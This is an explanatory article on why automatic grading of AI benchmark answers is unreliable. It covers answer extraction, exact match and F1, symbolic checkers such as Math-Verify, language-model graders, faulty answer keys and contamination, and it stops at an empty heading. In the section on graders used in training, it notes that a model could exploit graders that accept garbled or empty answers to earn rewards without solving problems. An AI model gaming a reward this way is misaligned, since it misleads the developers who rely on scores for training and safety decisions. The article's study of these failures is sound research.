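# Why automatic scoring of AI model answers is unreliable: answer matching, grader errors, faulty answer keys and benchmark contamination

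## How a benchmark score is made and how it can go wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring procedure, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Each question or task is called an item, and most items have an answer key, which is the answer the benchmark treats as correct. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model's score is the percentage of problems for which its final answer matches the key. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by them.

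A program called the grader usually marks the answers, because a benchmark can have thousands of items and developers run it again for every new version of a model. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models (the systems behind chatbots) and found that only 13.0% used any human ratings.

### From prompt to percentage

In an invented benchmark item, a shop has 48 boxes of 25 pencils, and the model is asked how many pencils that makes. The answer key is 1200. The evaluation program puts the question into a prompt, with an instruction to finish with the word "Answer:" and the result, and sends it to the model. The model writes a few lines of working and ends with "Answer: 1,200 pencils". The program then picks the final answer out of the response, a step called extraction. Here it uses a search pattern that takes whatever follows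 the last "Answer:" and returns "1,200 pencils". Clean-up then removes differences that the benchmark's designers consider irrelevant, in this case the comma and the unit. The result, 1200, matches the key, so the item gets a 1 rather than a 0. The benchmark score is the average over all items.

If the clean-up step had left the comma in place, the same answer would have scored 0, indistinguishable from the 0 for a wrong answer. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide for developers of such graders, says the main design risk is a rule so strict that it rejects valid answers or so permissive that it accepts wrong ones. It also advises developers to keep extraction separate from comparison, so they can tell whether the program found no answer or found one that did not match. Outsiders can seldom tell this from published scores. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language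 Models* (2024) notes that anyone without the extraction code and the model's outputs will struggle to separate how well a model follows the format from how often its answers are correct.

How much can these humble steps matter? Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. They write the score of a model m as a chain of functions:

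score(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Reading the formula from the inside out, D is the dataset, P turns its items into prompts, I is the procedure that runs the model on them, E extracts and scores the answers, and A aggregates the results. Changing any of the five can change the score even when the model stays the same.

Some of the failures they found changed a model's score by about 80 percentage points or more. One benchmark capped responses at five tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but the service that hosted OpenAI's GPT-5.4 required a cap of at least sixteen. Every request failed, the scoring script searched the error messages for answer letters, and GPT-5.4 received 0.3%. With the cap at sixteen, it scored 81.4%. On another benchmark, the same responses from a model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under a rule that required them to equal the key and 80.0% under a rule that covered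 only how each response began. A third task left unreadable responses out of the count. The script could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, and both were correct, so the model's official score was 100.0%. Its score over all 1,000 items was 0.2%.

These cases are extreme. Among the models whose scores changed at all with the choice of extraction or matching rule, the median effect was 1.3 points. Large errors are also easier to notice, because a score of 0.3% for a strong model is obviously suspicious. An error of a few points is not, yet neighbouring models on a leaderboard are often only a few points apart. When Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks under one standard set of choices, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Some of those choices are open to dispute, so the new order is not necessarily correct.

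The comparison step varies most between benchmarks. There are three main kinds of grader. Rule-based graders compare the extracted answer with the key as text, as a number or as a formula. The strictest rule, exact match, accepts an answer only if its text is identical to the key, usually after simple clean-up. A model grader is a language model that is given the response, often along with the key, and outputs a verdict. Program tests run model-written code and check how it behaves. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from open-source projects, a solution counts as correct only if the repaired program passes every test.

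Rules are the most common way to score answers. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they studied used exact match and 17.1% used model graders. They reviewed articles published between 2018 and 2024, and the share of benchmarks using model graders has probably grown since. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a survey of the software packages that run benchmarks, found scoring by direct rules, including unit tests, in 89.5% of the packages and averaging or similar summary statistics in 96.5%.

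### What a score has to assume

A score of 72% is a fact about one set of items. Readers want it as evidence of ability, that is, of how often the model would correctly answer questions of the same kind that it has never met. Benchmark results are therefore inferences, as Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, stress, although developers often present them as direct measurements. Set out as an argument, the inference has three premises:

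1. The grader accepts all correct answers and no others.
2. The answer key is right.
3. The model had not seen the items before the test.

If all three hold, and the items are a large enough and representative sample, the score is a fair estimate of the model's ability on questions like those in the benchmark. A broader conclusion, such as that the model "can reason", also depends on whether the items require reasoning.

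In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt a general form for such arguments from the theory of psychological testing, in which a measurement and a set of assumptions together imply a conclusion. They borrow the image of a bridge with several spans to show that one failed assumption can be enough to invalidate the inference, even if the others are sound. In practice, this means looking for the weakest assumption. For example, carefully checking the answer key does not make a benchmark reliable if its grader rejects one correct answer in ten.

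Grader errors and answer-key errors both produce wrong marks. If the key for the pencil problem wrongly read 1250, even a grader that compared answers perfectly would reject the correct answer, 1,200, and accept 1,250. Someone who solved the problem by hand would notice the mistake in the key.

Contamination is a model's exposure to the items, their answers or close variants before the test. Unlike a grader error or a faulty key, it can make a score misleading even when every answer is marked correctly. Suppose that the pencil problem had been on the web for years with its solution, and that the model had learned the text in training. The model answers 1,200, which is correct, and the key and the grader's verdict are correct too. But the model may have recalled the number, and it might fail on 46 boxes of 35 pencils. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*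 (2026) compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam, when they may not memorise the answers but will do better than students who never saw them.

A model that can solve 60% of new items and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. This overstates its ability by eight percentage points. Re-marking would not reveal the error, because every answer was marked correctly. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the training data or the model's results on new items.

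### How grading errors move a score

A grader can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. Let FP be the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and FN the false negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. Let p be the model's true accuracy on the items. Correct answers make up a fraction p of the total, and the grader lets 1 − FN of them through. Wrong answers make up 1 − p, and the grader lets FP of those through as well. So:

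observed accuracy = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) states the same identity in the terms of medical testing, where 1 − FN is the sensitivity of a test and 1 − FP its specificity. Subtracting p from both sides gives the bias, (1 − p)FP − p·FN. False positives push the score up and false negatives push it down, so the score is too high when p is below FP/(FP + FN) and too low when p is above it. In an example from the paper, FP is 0.3 and FN is 0.1, which puts the crossing point at 0.75. Weaker models then look better than they are, and stronger ones look worse. This grader also narrows the range of scores, giving 0.3 to a model that gets everything wrong and 0.9 to a perfect one.

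If the two rates are the same for every model, the ranking survives. The gap between two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − FN − FP, and their order stays the same so long as the two rates add up to less than one. The trouble starts when the rates differ from model to model. Suppose that model A is the better one but often writes its answers in forms that the grader does not recognise:

| | True accuracy p | FN | FP | Observed accuracy |
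|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.724 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.740 |

Model A is five points better than the other model but scores 1.6 points lower. The grader in this example is not bad by ordinary standards, since more than 99% of the answers it accepts from either model are correct.

Real graders make much the same errors. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based graders on answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but on average the rules rejected about 14% of correct answers. The rate of wrongful rejection was higher for stronger models, which is the pattern that removes model A's lead. This happens because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers the rules more often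 fail to recognise.

Graders have also reversed the ranking of real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but two model graders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both graders underestimated Gemma's accuracy and overestimated Qwen's. Biology was the worse of the two subjects in the main study. In mathematics, the models were almost equally accurate, but the graders produced a false gap of about four points.

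A grader with high overall accuracy can still distort a comparison if its bias differs between the two things being compared. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, traces this point to 1950s work in epidemiology and applies it to a comparison between prompts. The study's automatic grader, which checked responses for unsupported claims, agreed with a reference rater, itself a language model, on 92.4% of responses. But its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With 48 responses per prompt, chance could account for some of that spread. On a larger matched sample, though, the grader measured a difference of 9.3 points between two prompts, while the reference rater found 2.3.

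Adding items to a benchmark does not correct a grader's systematic errors. Averaging removes only random errors that cancel out, and Jo and Wilson point out that the usual practice of reporting a mean assumes that errors average to zero. If a grader rejects 10% of a model's correct answers, those errors all lower the score. As the benchmark grows, the score converges on the value given by the identity, which is not p. In the example above, if the two models' results are treated as independent, a benchmark of 100 items would wrongly rank model B ahead only slightly more often than not, while one of 10,000 items would do so about 99 times in 100. An ordinary error bar would shrink around the wrong value because it reflects only the number of items. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. With estimates of FP and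 FN, one can solve the identity for p, though the estimates introduce errors of their own.

### What depends on the number

Developers use benchmark scores to help decide which models to release and with what safeguards. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of one popular coding benchmark, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The audit describes accurate measurement as important for the company's deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. A score that is too low can hide a dangerous capability, and one that is too high can falsely support a claim that a model is reliable enough for some sensitive use.

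Graders are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way to train models on mathematics and code, the model attempts a problem and is rewarded if a grader marks its answer correct. A false negative withholds the reward for a correct solution. When Huang and colleagues added a small model grader to recheck answers that a rule-based grader had rejected, the trained model's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. False positives are more dangerous here, because training pushes the model towards whatever the grader accepts. Some model graders in the same experiments accepted meaningless answers, such as empty characters or garbled text, and a model in training could exploit such weaknesses to earn rewards without solving the problems. A grader's false positive rate can therefore be much higher by the end of training than the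 rate developers measured beforehand.

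## Comparing answers by rule: exact match and its successors

*SQuAD* (2016) introduced a reading test of more than 100,000 questions, each answered by a phrase from an accompanying passage. It scored answers in two ways that later benchmarks copied: by exact match, and by F1, which gives partial credit for words in common. The official scoring script, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, keeps online, cleans both the answer and the key in the same order:

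1. Convert everything to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Delete the articles "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce any run of spaces to one.

For exact match, the script then gives 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 if they are not. For F1, it splits each text into words and counts the words they share:

precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the key

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

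If a question has several keys, the answer gets its best score against any of them. Word order has no effect on F1.

Suppose a question asks which battle William of Normandy won in 1066. The key is "the Battle of Hastings" and a model answers "Hastings". Clean-up shortens the key to "battle of hastings", which still differs from the answer, so exact match gives 0. The answer's only word is in the key, so precision is 1. It is one of the key's three words, so recall is 1/3, and F1 is 0.5. If the key to another question is "Paris" and the model answers "not Paris", precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67. The wrong answer scores higher than the right one because F1 gives every word the same weight, whether it is "not" or "of".

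The clean-up also causes errors. Deleting punctuation removes decimal points and minus signs, so 3.5 matches 35 and −5 matches 5. Deleting articles shortens "hepatitis A" to "hepatitis". The rules work much better for phrases copied from a passage than for numbers or technical terms.

Even on such phrases, people do not score 100%. SQuAD measured human performance by collecting at least three human answers to each evaluation question and scoring the second against the others. People got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". *Quasar* (2017), a later question-answering test with free-form answers, marked its human testers down for typing "0" where the key had "zero". *Quasar* called the metrics far from perfect but suggested that comparisons between systems might still be meaningful.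 That defence holds only if the rules reject correct answers from every system at about the same rate.

### From a boxed answer to a verdict

Mathematical answers are harder to compare as text, because the same quantity can be written in infinitely many ways. Newer graders therefore convert the answer and the key into mathematical objects and compare those. A widely used example is Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open-source program that works in three steps.

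Math-Verify first extracts the final answer from the model's response. Models usually write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and many put the final answer inside the command `\boxed{}`. Math-Verify tries a list of search patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches several times, the program tries the last match first, and it keeps the first match it can convert.

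Next, the program parses the answer. It strips formatting commands and units, corrects common errors (it reads `frac13` as 1/3), reduces "x = 1" to 1 and converts 10% to 0.1. It then builds an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics.

The program runs the quickest tests first. It compares the two answers as text, then as numbers within a set tolerance. If neither test finds a match, it subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies, and a result of zero means they are equal. Sets, intervals and matrices have their own rules, such as comparing matrices element by element.

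*MARIO Eval* (Zhang, Li and Fan, 2024) gives an example that needs the subtraction. The problem is to factor 36 − 4x² completely, the key is 4(3 − x)(3 + x), and the model answers −4(x − 3)(x + 3). Both answers expand to 36 − 4x², so their difference is zero. But copying out the question, 36 − 4x², would also pass, because symbolic comparison checks only whether two expressions are equal in value, not whether the model has done what the problem asked.

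Math-Verify has a safeguard against one form of this. If the key is the interval (1, 2), it rejects the answer 1 < x < 2, because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise repeat the inequality as its answer. But it also rejects the answer of a model that has solved a harder inequality and states the solution in that form. Users can switch the safeguard off.

Hugging Face wrote Math-Verify after finding that its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, was giving some of them suspiciously low marks in mathematics. The old grader also used SymPy, but it made errors at every step. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists many, including these:

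| Step | Answer | Why the old grader failed |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars" | It looked only for a set closing sentence |
| Parsing | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | It could not read intervals |
| Parsing | A two-by-two matrix of fractions | It could not read matrices |
| Parsing | 100% | It could not read the percent sign |
| Comparison | 1/3 against 0.333333 | It did not allow for rounding |
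| Comparison | k = 1 against 1 | It did not resolve the variable |
| Comparison | {1} ∪ {1, 4} against {1, 4} | It could not compare sets |

The company then re-scored all 3,751 models ever submitted, using 1,324 difficult problems. The average score rose by 4.66 points. On algebra, where answers are often sets or matrices, the average gain was 8.27 points, and a few models gained nearly 90 points on an algebra subset. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because those models usually box their answers and the old grader could not find them. The mathematics top 20 changed almost completely. In the overall ranking, the top four stayed the same, but some models rose 200 places or more.

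Agreement with human marking is better evidence of a grader's quality than the scores it gives, since a grader that accepted every answer would give the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand a model's answers to the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The grader they built matched the human marks on 97.2% of answers, compared with 92.5% for the benchmark's own script and about 86% for two other research groups' scripts. On this test, the older scripts could misstate the model's true accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

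Their grader first decides what type of object the answer is, because "2, 3, 5" and "5, 3, 2" are the same set but different vectors, and (1, 2) may be a point or an interval. Sometimes the type is clear only from the question, so the grader can call a language model to read it, which raised agreement with the human marks to 97.9%. Letting the language model also judge whether two answers were equivalent, when the rules could not, raised it to 98.6%. On a second dataset, where most of the model's answers were wrong, every script agreed with the human marks at least 92% of the time. Rules are good at rejecting wrong answers, so a test set with many wrong answers makes a grader look more accurate.

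### The same responses under three scorers

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (May 2026) measured how much each step can matter. Two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, answered each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, eight times. The researchers then scored the same responses under three policies. Policy A searches the last 300 characters for "Answer:" and compares what follows with the key as text, after clean-up. Policy B does the same, but looks for a boxed answer if there is no "Answer:" line. Policy C uses Math-Verify for both extraction and comparison. The researchers also ran the models on AIME, a high-school competition whose answers are all whole numbers.

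| Model and benchmark | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |

The choice of scorer changes the smaller model's MATH-500 score by 77.8 points. Finding the boxed answers accounts for 59.6 points and symbolic comparison for the other 18.2. Symbolic comparison matters much less on AIME, as expected when the answers are whole numbers. Which model scores higher also depends on the scorer. On MATH-500, the larger model leads by 16.5 points under policy A and trails by 6.4 under policy B.

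Most of the answers that policy C recovers are clearly correct, such as 0.5 for 1/2 or 2√2 for √8. The study's examples also include x² − 2x + 1 for the key (x − 1)², which would be wrong if the problem asked for factors. The 18 points may therefore include a few answers that policy B was right to reject.

Policy A does so badly because the prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3 had learned in training to box its answers and often did only that. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues gave four Qwen3 models the same kind of instruction, with extended reasoning mode switched off. The smallest model scored 39.1% on MATH-500, compared with 81.0% when the prompt asked for a box and the scorer looked for one. Across three benchmarks, 18.1% of the smallest model's responses had the correct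 answer in a box that the scorer did not check, compared with 2.7% for the largest model.

Crediting those responses did not close the gap, and Sang and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar instruction also made the models reason worse. But their two conditions also used different comparison rules, one strict text matching and the other a more lenient equivalence check. The later study gives good reason to suspect that this difference contributed to the gap. With a similar instruction and extended reasoning on, Qwen3-8B reached 96.35% once the scorer could recognise equivalent answers.

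*Same Answer, New Box* (2026) calls its Qwen3 models "base" models, meaning the released versions before the study trained them further. The term more often refers to a model trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. Such a model may continue the problem with another problem, or reach a result and never state it as a final answer. In a pilot comparison, the study found that a base model gave no readable answer in 45.2% of its outputs, compared with 24.2% after reinforcement learning. Among the readable answers, accuracy was almost the same before and after training, at 55.8% and 56.7%. These figures imply overall scores of about 31% and 43%, so nearly all of the 12-point gain seems to have come from giving a readable answer more often.

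The pilot was an extreme case. In the paper's 46 main comparisons, the extractor failed on 13.1% of the base models' items and 12.0% of the trained models'. But extraction failures are a particular concern in studies of training methods, because training can teach a model the expected format and so remove the failures from the trained model's results but not the base model's. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most had reported starting scores well below the official ones, so it was unclear how much the new methods had improved the models.

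Further training can change how a model formats its answers even when that is not the goal. In the scorer study, Qwen3-8B's answers became plainer after it was trained to reason more briefly. On MATH-500, its score rose by 66 points under policy A and by 8 under policy B, but fell by 3 under policy C. The fall was mostly another extraction problem. The trained model often ended with "Answer: north" or "Answer: B" and no box, and Math-Verify's default settings find an unboxed answer of this kind only if it is a number or simple arithmetic. A fourth policy that could read these lines recovered 3.2 points for the trained model and at most 0.7 for the original, so there is little sign that the model's ability changed.

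### How often rules reject correct answers

The most thorough tests of rule-based graders come from research on reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues found that these graders rejected an average of 14% of correct answers in mathematics, but that the rate depended heavily on the material. They tested three graders on responses from a strong reasoning model and treated GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth, after checking 1,000 of them against two people's judgments. The graders rejected 5% to 8% of correct answers on the MATH dataset and 12% to 22% on a harder collection, where the one that relied mainly on text matching did worst. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65%.

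Judging some of the rejected answers requires knowledge of the question. One problem asks for an angle, the key is π/4 and the model answers 45°. In another, the key is the number of ways to choose four things from n, which the model writes out as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. Science answers can also be synonyms, such as "NaCl" and "sodium chloride", an example from *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). Cases like these are the main argument for trained model graders such as xVerify. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing symbolic comparison entirely with a language model.

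In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for false negatives on a larger scale. They had a model answer each of about 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed a common rule-based grader. Two language models then re-marked these responses and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. A manual check of 200 found only one mistake.

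The figure is a share of the rejected responses, not of all the model's responses, as the paper's abstract states. The false negative rate is much lower. The grader rejected 226,000 of about a million responses and accepted the other 774,000 or so. If nearly all of those it accepted were correct, it wrongly rejected 87,000 of roughly 861,000 correct answers, or about 10%, which is close to the average that Huang and colleagues found.

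Wording was the most common cause of false negatives, as when the key was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting came next, then notation, such as k < −5 for the interval (−∞, −5). Some of the paper's other categories are more debatable. It counts 1.3% as correct when the key is 1.27%, and 85.71 as correct when the key is 600/7, but these are false negatives only if the problem didn't require a more precise answer.

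False negatives are especially costly in GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that Xu and colleagues used. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, here eight, and each response gets a reward r of 1 or 0. The training signal for a response is its advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

(A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Suppose that two of the eight responses are correct but the grader marks both wrong. All the rewards are 0, so all the advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing from a problem that it can sometimes solve. If the grader recognises one of the two, that response gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. Training then discourages the unrecognised correct response as strongly as the wrong ones, and teaches the model to use the format that the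 grader can read.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, early in training, the grader marked every response in the group wrong for half of the problems. When language models re-marked the responses, the share of problems with no correct response was 35%. By the end of training, the grader had marked at least one correct response wrong on about half of the problems.

TinyV is a small language model that re-marks only the answers the rule has rejected. Using it during training raised one model's average over four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%, and another's from 57.2% to 60.0%. The gains came mostly from a new benchmark of 250 questions whose answers are hard for rules to check, where the first model's score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the three established benchmarks, that model's scores rose or fell by about one point. Huang and colleagues saw a larger effect in science, where rules miss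 more correct answers. Training with a rule alone raised a model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, from 36.4% to 41.4%. Adding a model grader to recheck rejected answers raised it to 45.0%.

The choice of grader therefore matters more for some kinds of answers than for others. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also trained models with both kinds of grader, and found that a strong model grader matters most when answers are hard to check. The choice made little difference on a training set made up largely of numerical competition answers. Many mathematics benchmarks have numerical answers because their designers chose questions that a rule could mark, so rules' low error rates on these benchmarks are weak evidence of how they would perform on other material.

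### Wrong answers that get through

Loose rules can easily accept wrong answers, which strict rules seldom do. A substring rule, for example, accepts any response that contains the key, so it accepts "1200" when the key is "12", "not Paris" when the key is "Paris", and any response that lists every option.

Extraction can also pick out the wrong part of a response. Many scorers take the last number as the final answer. Asked how many pencils are in 48 boxes of 25, a model might wrongly conclude that there are 1,250 and then add "by comparison, 48 × 25 is 1,200". The scorer would take 1,200 and mark the response correct. It would also reject "1,200 pencils, or 100 dozen", because the last number is 100. Multiple-choice answers have a similar problem. Hugging Face warns Math-Verify users that a search for A, B, C or D will often find a stray letter in the text. In "A careful reading favours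 C", for example, the search could take the first word as the answer.

Attempts to reduce false negatives can increase false positives. The fourth policy in the scorer study checks a response for both a boxed answer and an "Answer:" line, and accepts it if either matches the key, even if the two answers differ.

A response can also reach the right answer by invalid reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes several ways this happens. A model may find x = −5 where the correct value is 5, but if the question asks for the absolute value of x, the final answer is still correct. In what the paper calls a miracle step, a confused derivation breaks off and the correct result appears without justification. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), people checked solutions line by line for missing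 steps and misused concepts, because existing models were not good enough at finding the errors.

Both papers call such responses false positives. If the benchmark asks only for a final answer, though, the grader is right to accept them because that answer is correct. The mistake is treating the score as evidence of sound reasoning. This mistake is more serious when answers are easy to guess and a model has many attempts. A model with a 2% chance of guessing the answer on each try has an 87% chance of getting it at least once in 100 independent tries.

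### What rules are still good for

Rules remain attractive because they need little computation and their decisions can be traced. Comparing two short texts is almost instant, while even TinyV, designed to be light, added 6% to the cost of training, and the model grader that Huang and colleagues used added 25.7% to training time. A rule also gives the same verdict on the same response every time. When it makes a mistake, a developer can find the line of code responsible, fix it and re-score every stored response, as Hugging Face did for its leaderboard.

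This reproducibility depends on everyone running the same code. A scorer in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library uses symbolic comparison if Math-Verify is installed and plain text comparison if it is not, so two laboratories running the same script could get different scores. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes manual checks of several of these graders, warns that parsing can also alter the expression in the answer key. The scorer study recommends that developers publish the prompt, the extraction rule, the comparison method and the library version, and score every model in a comparison the same way.

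Another approach is to make the model submit an answer that needs no interpretation. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, does this. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the prompt specifies what type of object the answer must be, often an integer or a SymPy expression. The model submits a short Python function called `answer()`, which takes no input and returns an object of that type. The scoring program runs the function for up to 30 seconds. It doesn't have to search a page of reasoning for the final answer or infer whether (1, 2) is a point or an interval.

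Typed answers shift some of the work to the model, which can lose a mark for faulty code or for a function that runs too long. They also restrict what a benchmark can ask, since a proof or an explanation can't be written as just a number or a formula. They don't prevent wrong answer keys either. In June 2026, for example, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

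## Language models as graders

A model grader compares the response with the answer key using a prompt instead of a rule. The evaluation program fills a template with the question, the answer key and the response, sends it to a language model, and extracts a verdict, usually a single word or digit, from the output. Because the grader can interpret ordinary language, it can accept many of the correct answers that rules reject, but it can also make mistakes that no rule would make.

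### Grading with a key and without one

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared two kinds of grading prompt. One gives the grader the answer key and asks it to judge only whether the response matches the key, not whether the response is correct. The response must contain at least as much information as the key, so "Labrador" matches the key "dog", but not the reverse. Numbers must be within 1% of each other, and the grader must finish with a 0 or a 1. The other prompt leaves out the key and asks whether the response is correct to the best of the grader's knowledge.

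Grading is usually easier with an answer key, because the grader only has to check whether two answers mean the same thing. Otherwise it has to find the answer itself, which can be almost as hard as the benchmark item. But if the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, for example, countless networks qualify, and it is easier to look for a loop than to compare the response with every acceptable drawing.

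Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's π, which allows for agreement by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of responses on which two sets of verdicts agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given the average rate at which the two sets accept answers. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Raw agreement can be misleading. If a model gets 70% of its answers right, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the correct verdicts 70% of the time, but its π is −0.18.

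The researchers first tested the methods on one model's answers to the hardest problems in MATH, and took the verdicts of Math-Verify as the truth:

| Method | π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), with the key | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), with the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without the key | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |

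The small model with the answer key did far better than a model about 400 times its size without it. Multiple choice did worst, mostly because it gave credit for problems that the model could not solve without seeing the options. Options can also reveal the answer. When Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick answers from the options alone, it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options gives 10%. In one MMLU-Pro question about the total change in entropy when a gas expands, nine options end in "J/K" and the correct one is "0".

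Rule-based grading already works fairly well on MATH, so the stronger evidence comes from questions with answers in ordinary language. Two of the researchers marked about 800 responses from four models on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They kept only questions that had a single correct answer and that both considered specific enough to answer without options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On these questions, recent models given the answer key agreed with a human marker about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters came close. Models grading without the key did worse, and for two of the strongest, more than 80% of the errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

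The human markers compared each response with the key, so this result shows that the graders compare answers well, not that the keys are right. The selection also removed many questions in law, history and psychology, where several answers may be acceptable. The researchers did not test responses designed to fool the grader, such as a vague answer or a list of several possible ones. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model raises suspicion if it does well only with a model grader.

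Testing 17 models on free-form answers graded by DeepSeek-V3 cost no more than testing them on multiple choice. Models write longer responses when they see options, often because they solve the problem first and then go through the options one by one.

### Graders trained for the job

A developer can also train a model to mark answers. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained 14 such graders, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on many models' responses to a range of benchmarks. GPT-4o labelled each training response twice, using different prompts, and people checked the harder mathematics problems and any response on which the two labels differed. People checked every response in the test sets. To vary the format of the answers, the researchers also rewrote formulas in equivalent forms, replaced option letters with numerals and used more than 1,000 patterns to reword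 the sentence that states the final answer.

The six xVerify graders in the paper's main comparison graded 96.9% to 97.5% of responses correctly on benchmarks used in their training, and 95.5% to 96.7% on seven other benchmarks. GPT-4o, without special training, scored about 96% to 97% on both sets. The main benefit of xVerify is therefore lower cost, since its smallest grader came within about a percentage point of GPT-4o. Math-Verify scored only 65.9% on the first set, which included multiple-choice and classification questions that it was poorly suited to grade, but 86.7% on the mathematics questions alone.

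When most answers are wrong, a grader can have high accuracy and still misjudge many of the correct ones. The published scores imply that about four in five mathematics answers in the second set were wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would have been almost 80% accurate. The smallest xVerify grader's 91.9% accuracy on those questions is less impressive compared with that baseline.

A model can grade consistently but inaccurately. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026), GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen models scored 996 students' answers to science questions. Each model scored every answer three times, on five aspects such as whether the answer contradicted the key. The repeated scores agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.98 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Zhao and Li then counted an average of at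 least 3 out of 4 as correct and compared the results with the dataset's official labels. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.49 to 0.59.

The models also differed in strictness. GPT accepted 69% of the answers officially labelled correct, and Qianwen accepted 50%. The published figures imply that about 25% of all answers were labelled correct. GPT accepted 25% of all answers and Qianwen 17%. GPT's total matched the labels only because its false positives and false negatives cancelled out. Many of the answers were partly correct, though, so graders would probably agree more on short factual answers. A lower pass mark would also have reduced Qianwen's false negatives.

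### Responses with no answer in them

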